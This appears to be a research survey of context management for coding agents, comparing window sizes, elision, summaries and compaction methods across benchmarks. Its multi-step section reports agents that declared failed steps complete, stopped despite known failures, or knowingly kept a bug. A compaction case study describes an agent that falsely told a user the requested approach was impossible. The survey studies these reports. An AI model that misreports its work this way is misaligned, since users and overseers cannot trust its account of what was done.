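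The newer models may still cope better with their own old code. In the original runs, about three quarters of first checkpoints failed at least one test, before there was any old code to build on, and a mistake that the agent doesn't repair makes every later checkpoint fail too. The strict score therefore depends heavily on whether an agent thinks of every unusual case at the start. The leaderboard doesn't break scores down by stage, so it can't show whether they now decline less over the course of a problem.

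HumanLayer, a company that advises developers on managing context, ran a smaller test in August 2026. According to Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a summary on a browser company's site, the test covered six problems with 30 checkpoints, using one run per model and a fresh context at each checkpoint. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 10 checkpoints by the strict score. The Chinese model Kimi K3 passed 8 when one company hosted it and 7 when another did.

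HumanLayer's result of a third of checkpoints is probably higher than 14% because of its choice of problems. Sol, in the same version of Codex, also scores 14.3% on the full benchmark, and four of HumanLayer's six problems are among the 12 that Snorkel AI's catalogue rates as easy. The ranking means little with 30 checkpoints and one run each, and HumanLayer's author called the results directional. The author also doubted the quality rules, which flagged about 95% of Sol's lines, too many to distinguish good code from bad.

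HumanLayer has a stake in the subject, since *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, by dex, presents the company's methods for getting agents to work in large existing codebases. However, all the models in the test accumulated defects even though every checkpoint began with a fresh context, so the result doesn't promote fresh contexts.

### Steps that take hours

*MULTI-STEP SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, uses bigger steps and current models. It comes from the company Klavis AI and is unconnected with LOCA-bench. It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a request with a budget of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 in Java and then upgrades it release by release to 5.5. In others, it speeds up cryptographic libraries or moves old web applications to new frameworks. Each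 step starts from the code that the agent left behind, and an agent solves a task only if every step passes. Each of nine models attempted every task four times.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Steps passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5 | 56.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1 | 40.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5 | 35.8 |
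| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0 | 24.4 |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4 | 13.9 |

Across all models, agents passed 40.7% of steps in the first fifth of a task and 27.8% in the last fifth. The share of runs that had passed every step so far fell faster, from 34.9% to 9.0%, but a decline in this share is almost inevitable because a run that fails one step never counts again.

Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass but only 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. If steps were independent, Opus 5.5, which passed 56.8% of steps, would complete an average task of 8.3 steps about 1% of the time (0.568^8.3), but it completed 18.5% of tasks. Bad code carried from one step to the next would produce this pattern, but so would tasks that are hard for a model throughout. The grading would too, because most steps retest earlier behaviour, so an old fault can fail a new step.

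Zeng, Liu and Lin plan to add runs in which each step starts from a reference solution, which would help separate these causes. Until then, individual tasks offer hints. One task asks for a program that executes Ethereum transactions, then for 13 upgrades that follow the cryptocurrency's history. Between 13 and 16 of the 36 runs passed each of the first seven steps, with no downward trend, so the first six upgrades did no visible damage. The number fell to between 3 and 6 in the last three steps, but those steps are also harder because they introduce new kinds of transaction and difficult cryptography.

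The paper doesn't specify whether each step begins a new session, but most tasks include an instruction to keep a handoff note in the project's files, which suggests that it does. When the same model both passed and failed a step, its passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. Time is only a rough proxy for tokens, but if long transcripts were the main cause of failure, the failing sessions would probably have lasted longer.

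Failing agents mostly stopped because they thought they had finished or were willing to leave gaps. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Zeng, Liu and Lin had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 2,157 final reports without telling it which steps had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent had reported the work complete and named no problem. In another 26%, it named specific failures and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

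An agent's report that a step is done is weak evidence that it is. When an agent reported completion without reservations, the step had still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Reports from Opus 5.5 were more reliable, with a failure rate of 26% against 43% for all its steps. Those from Grok 4.7 were hardly informative, at 82% against 86%. Often the agent had checked its work only against the public tests or its own tests. On a task about laying out web pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test, but only two of those tests covered one layout feature that had 22 tests in the hidden set.

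These false reports limit how much a context reset can help. If one session ends with a broken feature marked as working, its notes will probably pass the mistake on to the next. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation specified zero. It left the error in place because the code inherited from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

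## One agent run at four window sizes, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens

A September 2026 study of harness design for coding agents changed the window and kept the tasks fixed, whereas most of the experiments so far changed the text, the environment or the code within a fixed window. The researchers ran the same agent with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, and at each size they tried five policies for handling a transcript that grows too long.

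The four models have openly available weights. Three are versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and the fourth is Mistral AI's Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. The tasks were the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent got one attempt at each task, with at most 300 steps. The harness enforced the window as a budget, so each model was the same at every window size.

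### The five policies

- **No management.** The transcript keeps growing, and the run fails if it overflows.
- **Elision.** Each old tool result becomes a one-line stub, which gives the length of the missing text and tells the model to read the file or run the command again if it needs the result.
- **Elision with recall.** The harness also stores the missing text and puts a number in the stub. The model can call a tool with that number to get the text back word for word.
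- **Summaries.** In a separate call, the same model summarises the oldest part of the transcript under fixed headings, such as files touched, pending work and errors. The summary replaces that part, and later calls update it.
- **Staged.** The harness combines all three, starting with elision because it needs no extra model call.

The staged policy always keeps the instructions at the start of the transcript and the most recent turns at the end. It acts at two thresholds, 60% and 85% of what the researchers call the usable window. Past the first, it elides old tool results. If the transcript still reaches the second, it writes a summary. The recent turns that it leaves alone may fill 30% of the usable window, and always include at least the last two. If the whole window counts as usable, the token counts are:

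| | 32,000-token window | 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Elision starts | 19,200 | 76,800 |
| Summaries start | 27,200 | 108,800 |
| Recent turns kept in full | 9,600 | 38,400 |

The real thresholds may be lower, because the researchers allowed replies of up to 16,384 tokens. If the harness reserved that much space for the reply, elision in the 32,000-token window would start at about 9,400 tokens.

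*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool results make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of a coding agent. If that share holds here, one round of elision in the small window cuts the older 9,600 tokens of a 19,200-token transcript to about 1,500. With the 9,600 recent tokens, that leaves roughly 11,100, and the next round starts after the agent adds another 8,000. The harness cuts each tool result off at 24,000 characters, or about 6,000 tokens, so two long results are enough to trigger it. In the large window, the agent can add about 32,000 tokens between rounds. Elision keeps the model's own messages, so the transcript left after each round keeps growing, and a long run eventually needs a summary.

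### What a larger window added

The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that the agent solved, averaged over the four models.

| Policy | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 10.0 | 34.3 | 45.2 | 48.1 |
| Elision | 44.9 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| Elision with recall | 45.7 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| Summaries | 46.3 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| Staged | 45.7 | 49.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |

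Managing the transcript raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. The share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 78.7% at 32,000 tokens to 8.7% at 128,000, and no managed run overflowed at any size.

The fourfold increase in window size added 38 points without management but only 5 with it, and nearly all of those 5 came from the first doubling, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The average over the four managed policies was 50.2% at 64,000 tokens and 50.8% at 128,000. A managed agent with 64,000 tokens also did slightly better than an unmanaged one with 128,000.

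On Terminal-Bench, the gains from management started smaller than on SWE-bench and shrank more slowly, measuring 9.5, 7.5, 4.8 and 2.8 points as the window grew. Overflow in unmanaged runs fell from 61.0% to 12.1%, and their success rate rose steadily from 18.8% to 26.7%. The managed average was 28.3% in the smallest window and 29.5% in the largest, with a peak of 30.5% at 64,000 tokens. With only 89 tasks, most of the differences for a single model and policy could be due to chance, but the averages changed in the same direction as on SWE-bench.

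Some models depended on the window much more than others. In the next table, "managed" is the average of the four managed policies on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B, unmanaged | 9.4 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| Nemotron-3 30B, managed | 21.6 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Nemotron-3 120B, unmanaged | 11.4 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B, managed | 41.8 | 43.5 | 44.6 | 44.4 |
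| Nemotron-3 550B, unmanaged | 6.4 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| Nemotron-3 550B, managed | 54.8 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, unmanaged | 12.6 | 52.8 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, managed | 64.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.7 |

Without transcript management, Nemotron-3 550B solved 32 of the 500 issues in the smallest window and 299 in the largest. With management, it solved about 274 and 330. Most of the ninefold difference without management came from runs that the harness ended too early. In the smallest window, the unmanaged 550B model scored below the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 model, so a ranking under those conditions would have put the models in the wrong order.

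With management, the 550B model gained about 10 points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, more than any other model. It works in more steps than Mistral (a median of 70 or more per task, compared with about 50), so its transcripts probably went through more rounds of elision in a tight window. With management and a 32,000-token window, Mistral solved 64.4% of issues, only 3 points less than it solved unmanaged with 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, management raised Mistral's score by only 0.3 points. At that size, all four policies differed from the unmanaged runs by more than chance would explain for the 550B model, but none did for Mistral.

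### Elision against summaries

At every window size, the averages of the four managed policies were within two points of each other. Individual models showed larger differences between policies in the smallest window, but no one policy was best for all of them. The 550B model solved 58.4% of issues with summaries and 51.4% with elision alone, while the 120B model solved 39.6% with summaries and 43.0% with elision alone.

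The policies differed more in cost. At 32,000 tokens, an average SWE-bench task with the 550B model cost $2.57 with elision alone, $1.25 with summaries and $1.45 with the staged policy. Elision alone kept the transcript just under the limit, so the model reread an almost full window at every step, while a summary shortened it much further. Across all window sizes, the staged policy was the cheapest of the managed policies in seven of the eight pairings of model and benchmark. The researchers recommend it for its lower cost, since it wasn't better at solving tasks. Their prices don't account for caching. When a policy rewrites an old part of the transcript, the provider must reprocess everything after it without the cache discount, so the savings from all of these policies would be smaller in practice.

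Lindenbauer and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier with older models. They ran five model set-ups on SWE-bench Verified with three policies: keeping the full transcript, removing all tool results older than ten turns, and summarizing. With the full transcript, Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 53.4% of issues at $1.29 each. It solved 54.8% at $0.61 with old tool results removed, and 53.8% at $0.64 with summaries. In most set-ups, removal and summaries each cut the cost by about half without a clear loss of success.

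The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, which solved 40.4% of issues with the full transcript, 36.4% with elision and 31.4% with summaries. Its window was a million tokens, so the full transcript was unlikely to overflow it. Shortening the transcript could therefore help only by reducing context rot, and the loss of information evidently outweighed any such benefit. But without reasoning, the same model did slightly better with either elision or summaries than with the full transcript, so the result doesn't hold for this model in general.

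### Why agents rarely fetched back elided text

Adding recall to elision made no measurable difference, even though recall lets the model undo deletions and so should remove elision's main drawback. In 32 comparisons with the same model, benchmark and window, elision with recall scored higher than plain elision 15 times, lower 14 times and the same three times, and its average score was 0.36 points lower.

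The models rarely used the recall tool. In more than half of the 64 settings that offered it, no agent called it once. Calls averaged 0.54 per task in the 32,000-token window and 0.007 in the 128,000-token window. The larger models almost never called it at any window size. Nemotron-3 30B, the weakest model, used it most. On Terminal-Bench in the smallest window, it made 4.3 calls per task and solved three fewer tasks than with plain elision.

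The instructions may be partly responsible. According to the tool's description, the model could often read the file or run the command again, and recall was for output it couldn't easily reproduce, such as an old test log. But this is also good advice for a coding agent, because the stored copy of a file is out of date after an edit, and rereading the file gives the current version.

Agents reread files to recover tool results they have lost. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted tool results from the transcripts of two coding agents once the results were two turns old. They chose which results to delete at random, so any difference in later behaviour must come from the deletion. One of the agents, Trae, reread 21% to 28% of the deleted file contents, compared with 7% to 9% of those that remained. With every old tool result deleted,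 it still solved 70 of 100 tasks, compared with about 75 normally, but a typical run took 73% more turns. The agents recovered most of what they needed by taking extra steps, and recall could have raised their success rate only if they were failing for lack of that information.

The same figures show that the agents never reread most of the deleted text. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, searched transcripts of benchmark runs for later uses of tool results. They counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a path or a number. By that measure, agents used 27% of the tokens in tool results and used nothing from 36% of the results. The measure misses lines that influenced the model without giving it a value to repeat, so the true share of tokens used is probably higher.

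Recall should matter more when the agent can't get the information any other way. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested this with short artificial tasks in which the agent saw a fact early on and needed it much later, after a 24,000-token window had dropped the turn that contained it. The two conditions differed only in whether the agent could look the fact up again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could and in 15 when it couldn't, about as often as guessing among the ten options would. Claude Haiku 5.5 also succeeded in all 200 when it could look the fact up, but in none when it couldn't, because it declined to guess.

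In a SWE-bench task, nearly everything the agent reads is still on disk, and it can rerun the tests. A long project has more facts that exist only in the transcript, such as the reason for rejecting a design, or an error that appeared once and never recurred. The benchmarks in the September study include few cases where recall of such facts could help.

Even then, the model has to notice that something is missing and decide to look for it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes an artificial memory test in which the software automatically retrieved stored text whenever a question called for it. The system kept about 95% of the facts however often it shortened its context, while repeated summaries lost about half. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), which studied how coding agents continue after compaction, the agents had to request the text themselves. Several noticed that something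 was missing but didn't use their recall tool. One wrote that an earlier investigation had been compacted, guessed what its conclusion "was probably", and continued from that guess. A harness that searches its archive automatically might therefore make better use of stored text than one that only gives the model a search tool.

### Avoided overflow or relief from context rot

Managing a transcript could help by preventing overflow, and keeping the text short might also reduce context rot. The researchers' analysis of individual runs suggests that the benefit comes from preventing overflow.

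GPT-5.5 labeled each turn on SWE-bench as searching for the bug, reproducing it, fixing it, checking the fix, or something else. Human annotators agreed with about 94% of the labels they checked. In the 32,000-token window, the median unmanaged run lasted 20 to 30 turns, depending on the model. Most unmanaged runs ended while the agent was still searching, and few got as far as checking a fix. With management, the median run lasted 50 to 180 turns, and the agent did the same kinds of work in the same order but got further.

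At 128,000 tokens, management barely changed how the agents worked. The 550B model's median run lasted 70 turns without management and 71 to 74 with it, and agents reworked files they had already edited about as often either way.

For the failed runs in the largest window, GPT-5.5 also identified the earliest stage that had gone wrong. The 550B model failed 201 issues without management and 171 with the staged policy. The policy's runs had 14 fewer failures to find the right file, 7 fewer to find the right place in that file, and 10 fewer from a wrong fix, but one more at the checking stage. This fits the explanation that the policy helped by preventing overflow, since runs that stop early would mostly fail at the first two stages. However, a model confused by a long transcript might also search badly.

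A calculation from the averages leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that every run that overflows fails, and that with management it would have succeeded as often as the average managed run. The gain from management should then be the overflow rate multiplied by the managed success rate:

- at 32,000 tokens, 0.787 × 45.6 = 35.9 points, against a measured gain of 35.7;
- at 128,000 tokens, 0.087 × 50.8 = 4.4 points, against a measured gain of 2.7.

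On Terminal-Bench, the formula predicts gains of 17.3 and 3.6 points, and the measured gains were 9.5 and 2.8. The predictions are mostly too high, probably because the tasks that overflow are longer and harder than average. None of the four measured gains needs an explanation beyond the formula.

These results don't rule out context rot. Elision removes both distracting and useful text, so the benefit of a shorter transcript could cancel out the loss of information. But the managed agents did worst, by about 5 points, in the smallest window, where the harness kept the transcript below 32,000 tokens throughout, so that benefit can't be large at these lengths. At 128,000 tokens, many runs finished before reaching the policies' first threshold. The study therefore provides little evidence about how an agent performs with 100,000 tokens in its transcript, the length at which many practitioners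 expect trouble.

### A second test, up to 262,144 tokens

One independent experiment went beyond 128,000 tokens. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B on 169 SWE-bench Verified issues at three window sizes, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. In the control condition, the run stopped when the transcript filled the window. In the other condition, the harness, which Lewis built, shortened old tool results once the window was half full, keeping the beginning and end of each. If the agent kept repeating a failed command, the harness also told it to change approach, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shortening.

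| Window (tokens) | Issues solved, control | Issues solved, old results shortened | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 |

As in the September study, the gain disappeared once the transcripts fit in the window. Fewer than 1% of runs filled the largest window, where shortening the transcript neither helped nor hurt.

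The managed agent still solved 14 more issues with 262,144 tokens than with 43,008, a gain of about 8 points, while the September study found almost no gain between 64,000 and 128,000. The starting point probably explains part of this difference, since the September agents were improving too in the range that includes 43,008 tokens. Lewis's harness also never wrote summaries. Lewis ran the three window sizes one after another, so other differences between the campaigns may have contributed.

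The loss was larger on tasks that require a lot of reading. Lewis chose 316 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, because an earlier run had read a great deal before its first edit on them. The control solved 31 issues with a window of 49,152 tokens and 101 with 262,144. Shortening old results raised the total to 72 with the smaller window and left it about the same, at 99, with the larger one. Shortening therefore made up 41 of the 70-issue difference between the controls, and closing the rest required either a larger window or a better way of managing the smaller one. This comparison is rougher than the first because Lewis used different versions of the harness at the two sizes.

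### Real sessions are longer

The September study tested none of the leading proprietary models and ran each setting only once per task. Its largest window, 128,000 tokens, is about an eighth of what current Claude, GPT and Gemini models offer. It also used benchmark tasks, which are much shorter than real coding-agent sessions.

Park and colleagues measured that difference in November 2026. They compared their own benchmark runs, which used newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to two public collections of real sessions, TraceLab and FreeInference. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) gathered the 4,265 sessions in *TraceLab* from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The ranges in the table cover the averages for different models, and the more capable models tend to have shorter sessions.

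| Sessions | Average length (tokens) | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 19,000–43,000 | 8–63 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 28,000–62,000 | 10–72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 23,000–50,000 | 11–62 |
| TraceLab | 99,000 | 84 |
| FreeInference | 140,000 | 87 |

Park and colleagues say real runs are two to three times as long as benchmark runs. That fits the longest benchmark runs, but real runs are five to seven times as long as the shortest ones.

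If what matters is session length relative to the window, an average real session in a 128,000-token window is roughly comparable to a benchmark session in a window of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Managing the transcript added 16 to 36 points on SWE-bench Verified at those smaller sizes, so the 2.7 points it added at 128,000 tokens probably understate the benefit in daily use. In a million-token window, however, the average real session would fill only a tenth to a seventh of the space, and overflow would be rare.

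Real sessions also vary widely in length. The median session in TraceLab has one request and 25 tool calls, while the average is nine requests and 101 tool calls. A few very long sessions account for most of the work, and the median model call includes about 119,000 tokens of earlier transcript. Zhu and colleagues found that 9.7% of sessions were compacted at least once, with a rate of 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude Code. They attribute the difference to Codex's smaller window at the time.

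These sessions come mostly from researchers who build computer systems, so other programmers' sessions may look different. Transcripts on a commercial platform seem to be somewhat shorter. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports on about 2.2 million requests that agents sent to the Chinese model GLM-5.3 over four days, and the median request contained between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. The paper compares these with a public set of agent requests, where the median was between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. About a third of the requests in that set contained more than 200,000 tokens, too many for any of the September study's four windows.

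## Shortening the transcript: compaction and pruning

When a session runs much longer than its window, the harness has to shorten the transcript several times, and each time the model loses part of what it has read and decided. In the September comparison of five policies, the method of shortening made little difference to the success rate. But benchmark sessions are short, and small losses in each round may add up over a longer session.

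### Summaries of summaries

Many harnesses have the model write a summary once the transcript reaches a set length. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, lists Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI among them. The model then works from the summary plus any new messages and tool results, so the next summary condenses the first summary and not the original text. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each round can therefore only discard more. The agent can recover a lost detail only by looking it up again.

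Suppose an agent is investigating logins that expire too early. It finds that a test fails when the computer is set to Auckland time and passes in London time. The first summary contains the line "expiry test fails in Auckland time, passes in London time, cause unknown". The agent then works on something else for two hours, and the second summary, which must also cover that work, shortens the line to "one expiry test was failing". The shorter line is still true, but it omits the time zones. The agent continues from this summary, runs the test in London time, sees it pass, and marks the bug as fixed.

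If each summary kept a given detail 90% of the time, the detail would survive ten summaries 35% of the time. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured this kind of loss on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but not read. The task sets three rules: don't copy the existing program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

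The first summary lost a third of the rules, and the next nine together lost about another third, or about 7% of the remaining rules each. If every round had lost a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would have survived all ten. A rule that got into the first summary was usually copied from each summary to the next. *What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts the opposite pattern, with errors growing faster than the number of summaries because a mistake in one affects the next. That may still be true of false statements, which Salle and colleagues didn't count. They also used only two ProgramBench tasks, and runs with ten compactions may differ from runs with one.

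Losing rules had little effect on scores. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, although the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lower setting and no more than about two at the higher. Earlier compaction did hurt the older GPT-5.3-Codex. On PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce a research paper, it scored 0.38 at the lower setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. Salle and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the benchmarks' design, in which the goal never changes and the agent can recover nearly everything from disk except the rules. In real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

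A single summary can also lose a decision. *Wait...what was I doing?* examines a session in which Qwen3.8-27B worked out how to do exactly what the user had asked. After the first compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The model had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the harness, Pi, doesn't pass to the summariser.

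The researchers, Woolford and Suzuki, restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods and 15 times with no compaction. All 15 uncompacted runs kept to the decision. Runs using a rule-based method that preserves all of the agent's visible messages word for word kept to it about twice as often as runs using Pi's summaries or another rule-based method, which keeps only the most recent messages. Woolford and Suzuki designed the most successful method and tested it on one session, but the uncompacted runs show that compaction caused the agent to depart from the decision.

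### CliffCompaction's two rules

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, try to prevent this kind of drift by avoiding summaries altogether. Their harness may drop text or cut it short but never rephrases it, and it never compacts text that it has already compacted. When the transcript reaches a chosen threshold, the harness does the following:

- It drops every tool result longer than 500 characters and keeps the shorter ones whole.
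- It cuts each tool call to a signature of about 150 characters, which usually includes the tool's name and the file or command.
- It cuts the model's reasoning to 300 characters per turn.
- It keeps the system prompt, the task description and the most recent turns unchanged.

Just before each compaction, the context contains the block that the harness wrote at the previous compaction, followed by the text added since. The harness builds the new block from the added text alone and discards the old block. A fact therefore disappears at the second compaction after the agent read it, unless the agent has used or repeated it since.

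In the Auckland example, the test command with its time zone and the short error message would survive the first compaction word for word. The second would delete both. The agent would then have no information about the failing test, but it also wouldn't have a vague note that could mislead it.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as trading recall (how much old information stays available) for precision (how faithful the remaining text is). They argue that an agent notices an obvious gap and rereads the file, but assumes it already knows enough when it has a plausible summary. On SWE-bench Verified, with Kimi K2.7 and a 16,000-token threshold, agents reread files 10.9 times per task with the full transcript. CliffCompaction added 5.0 rereads and summaries added 2.4. This fits their argument, but agents may also have reread less with summaries because the summaries contained what they needed.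 The success rates, 71.3% and 70.3%, are too close to show which explanation is right.

The rules suit tasks with only one user message. The published algorithm keeps the first user message in full but has no step for keeping later ones, so a mid-session instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" could disappear at the next compaction.

### Results on short and long tasks

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Nguyen and colleagues used the benchmark's standard harness, Terminus-2, but replaced its summaries with their method. The table gives the success rate and cost per task at each threshold. They don't state the number of runs for every setting, but the main Kimi results match averages over three runs of the 89 tasks.

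| Model and method | Full context | 32K | 16K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, CliffCompaction | 59.2% ($0.40) | 61.4% ($0.24) | 61.4% ($0.19) | 50.0% ($0.25) |
| Kimi K2.6, summaries | – | 58.4% ($0.24) | 55.5% ($0.26) | 43.0% ($0.60) |
| GLM 5.1, CliffCompaction | 49.8% ($0.54) | 53.2% ($0.34) | 54.3% ($0.27) | 44.9% ($0.19) |

With a 16,000-token threshold, CliffCompaction halved the cost without lowering the success rate. Its gains over the full transcript, 2 points for Kimi and 4.5 for GLM, are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that a shorter transcript made the agents better. Its 6-point lead over summaries at the same threshold is more convincing, because both averages varied by only about a point.

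Nearly all the savings came from rereading less text. With GLM 5.1 and no compaction, cached input made up 78% of the bill. CliffCompaction cut that part from $0.43 to $0.09 per task, while the other costs rose by $0.06 because each compaction breaks the cache. These figures assume that caching always works, but the providers' actual charges fell by similar proportions with a 16,000-token threshold, by 53% for Kimi and 55% for GLM. Compaction saved less on short tasks. On SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness, the same threshold cut Kimi's cost only from $0.19 to $0.17 and lowered its success rate from 73.9% to 71.9%.

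KernelBench has much longer sessions, some of more than a million tokens. At its hardest level, the agent gets 50 neural network programs and has to write GPU code that runs each one faster than PyTorch, the standard neural network library. The score is the geometric mean of the speedups. Nguyen and colleagues removed the agent's ability to stop early, so it kept trying until it ran out of steps or space.

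Without compaction, Kimi K2.7 reached a speedup of 1.30, and 98% of its sessions overflowed the 256,000-token window before the 200-step limit, half of them by about step 99. With CliffCompaction at a 128,000-token threshold, it reached 2.23 after 200 steps and 3.58 after 400. GPT-5-mini reached 2.09 after 200 steps, while AdaExplore, a system built for this kind of problem, reached 1.78 with the same model.

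The comparison with no compaction mainly shows the cost of overflow. To test whether avoiding summaries helps, we need the results of other compaction methods with the same model and 400 steps:

| Method | Speedup | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest turns as new ones arrive | 2.86 | $21.52 |
| Summaries | 3.47 | $8.10 |
| Summaries, plus clearing old tool results | 3.33 | $12.84 |
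| CliffCompaction | 3.58 | $8.32 |

Summaries came within about 3% of CliffCompaction's speedup at a slightly lower cost. Nguyen and colleagues don't report run-to-run variation for these scores, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A million-token session needs at least seven compactions at this threshold, which should be enough for drift to appear. But KernelBench counts the best program from any step, so an agent that later forgets something can't lower its score. The test shows that an agent can work productively through many compactions, but it gives little evidence that drift was holding back the agents that used summaries.

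### Masking old tool results

CliffCompaction is a stricter version of elision, which Lindenbauer and colleagues call masking in *The Complexity Trap*. In their tests, masking and summaries each usually halved the cost, but masking was cheaper in four of the five model set-ups.

One reason is that summaries made runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. The calls that write the summaries also accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost, since they can reuse little cached text.

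However, their experiment provides little evidence about drift. Each new summary incorporated the previous one, but the harness wrote the first after 31 turns and another every 21 turns after that, so a run of 52 turns had one or two summaries.

Lindenbauer and colleagues then combined the methods on 50 issues, masking throughout and postponing the first summary to turn 53. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. Keeping the last ten turns of tool results worked well in SWE-agent, but it sharply reduced the success rate in OpenHands until they raised the number to 58. They think this is because OpenHands leaves failed commands in the transcript, so ten turns there contain less useful information.

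### Choosing what to remove

Fixed rules like these apply whether or not a piece of text still matters. Three systems from mid-2026 are more selective. *SWE-MeM* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to compress its own history, *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) filters each tool result, and *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) changes how the harness stores files. The table compares each system with an agent that keeps its whole transcript.

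| System and model | What it removes | Who decides | Success rate | Tokens or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-MeM, Qwen3-Coder-30B | A range of past steps, replaced by a summary | The trained model | 51.6% → 60.2% | 5% fewer tokens |
| SWE-Pruner Pro, MiMo-V2-Flash | Lines of tool results | A classifier that reads the model's internal state | 65.2% → 69.0% | 7% more input tokens |
| SWE-Pruner Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Next | Lines of tool results | The same kind of classifier | 68.2% → 67.0% | 14% fewer input tokens |
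| CORVUS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Old and duplicate copies of files | The model picks files, the harness updates them | 28.1% → 29.5% | 44–50% lower cost, without caching |

In SWE-MeM, the model can call a compression tool at any step. It specifies the first and last step to replace, writes the summary, and adds a note of the remaining work. The harness gives it the step number and the amount of space left. Gao and colleagues first ran a Qwen agent with GPT-5.1 deciding when to compress and writing the summaries. They trained the Qwen model on the successful runs and then used reinforcement learning. The trained model worked in a 32,000-token window. The untrained model scored 51.6% with a 256,000-token window and 38.6% with a 32,000-token window. The trained model took 24% more steps than the untrained model with the larger window, but its steps were shorter.

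Despite this freedom, the model mostly compressed when it was running out of space. Even after the training stage meant to teach earlier compression, only about 15% of its calls to the tool came before space was short. When Gao and colleagues made it compress at a fixed threshold instead, the success rate fell from 60.2% to 57.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 issues. The tool can also compress an earlier summary again, so drift is still possible with SWE-MeM.

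SWE-Pruner Pro shortens each tool result soon after it arrives. The model reads the full result once and writes its next message. A small classifier uses the model's internal representation of the text to label each line as keep or drop, and only the kept lines stay in the transcript for later turns. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 22,609 tool results labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and didn't change the coding model.

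On questions about code, pruning saved up to 39% of tokens with little change in answer quality. On bug fixing, MiMo-V2-Flash solved 19 more issues but made 18% more calls, which cancelled out the token savings, while Qwen3-Coder-Next used fewer tokens but solved 6 fewer issues. Pruning added about 8% to the time the model spent generating text. Because the classifier needs access to the model's internal state, outside developers can't use it with Claude or GPT.

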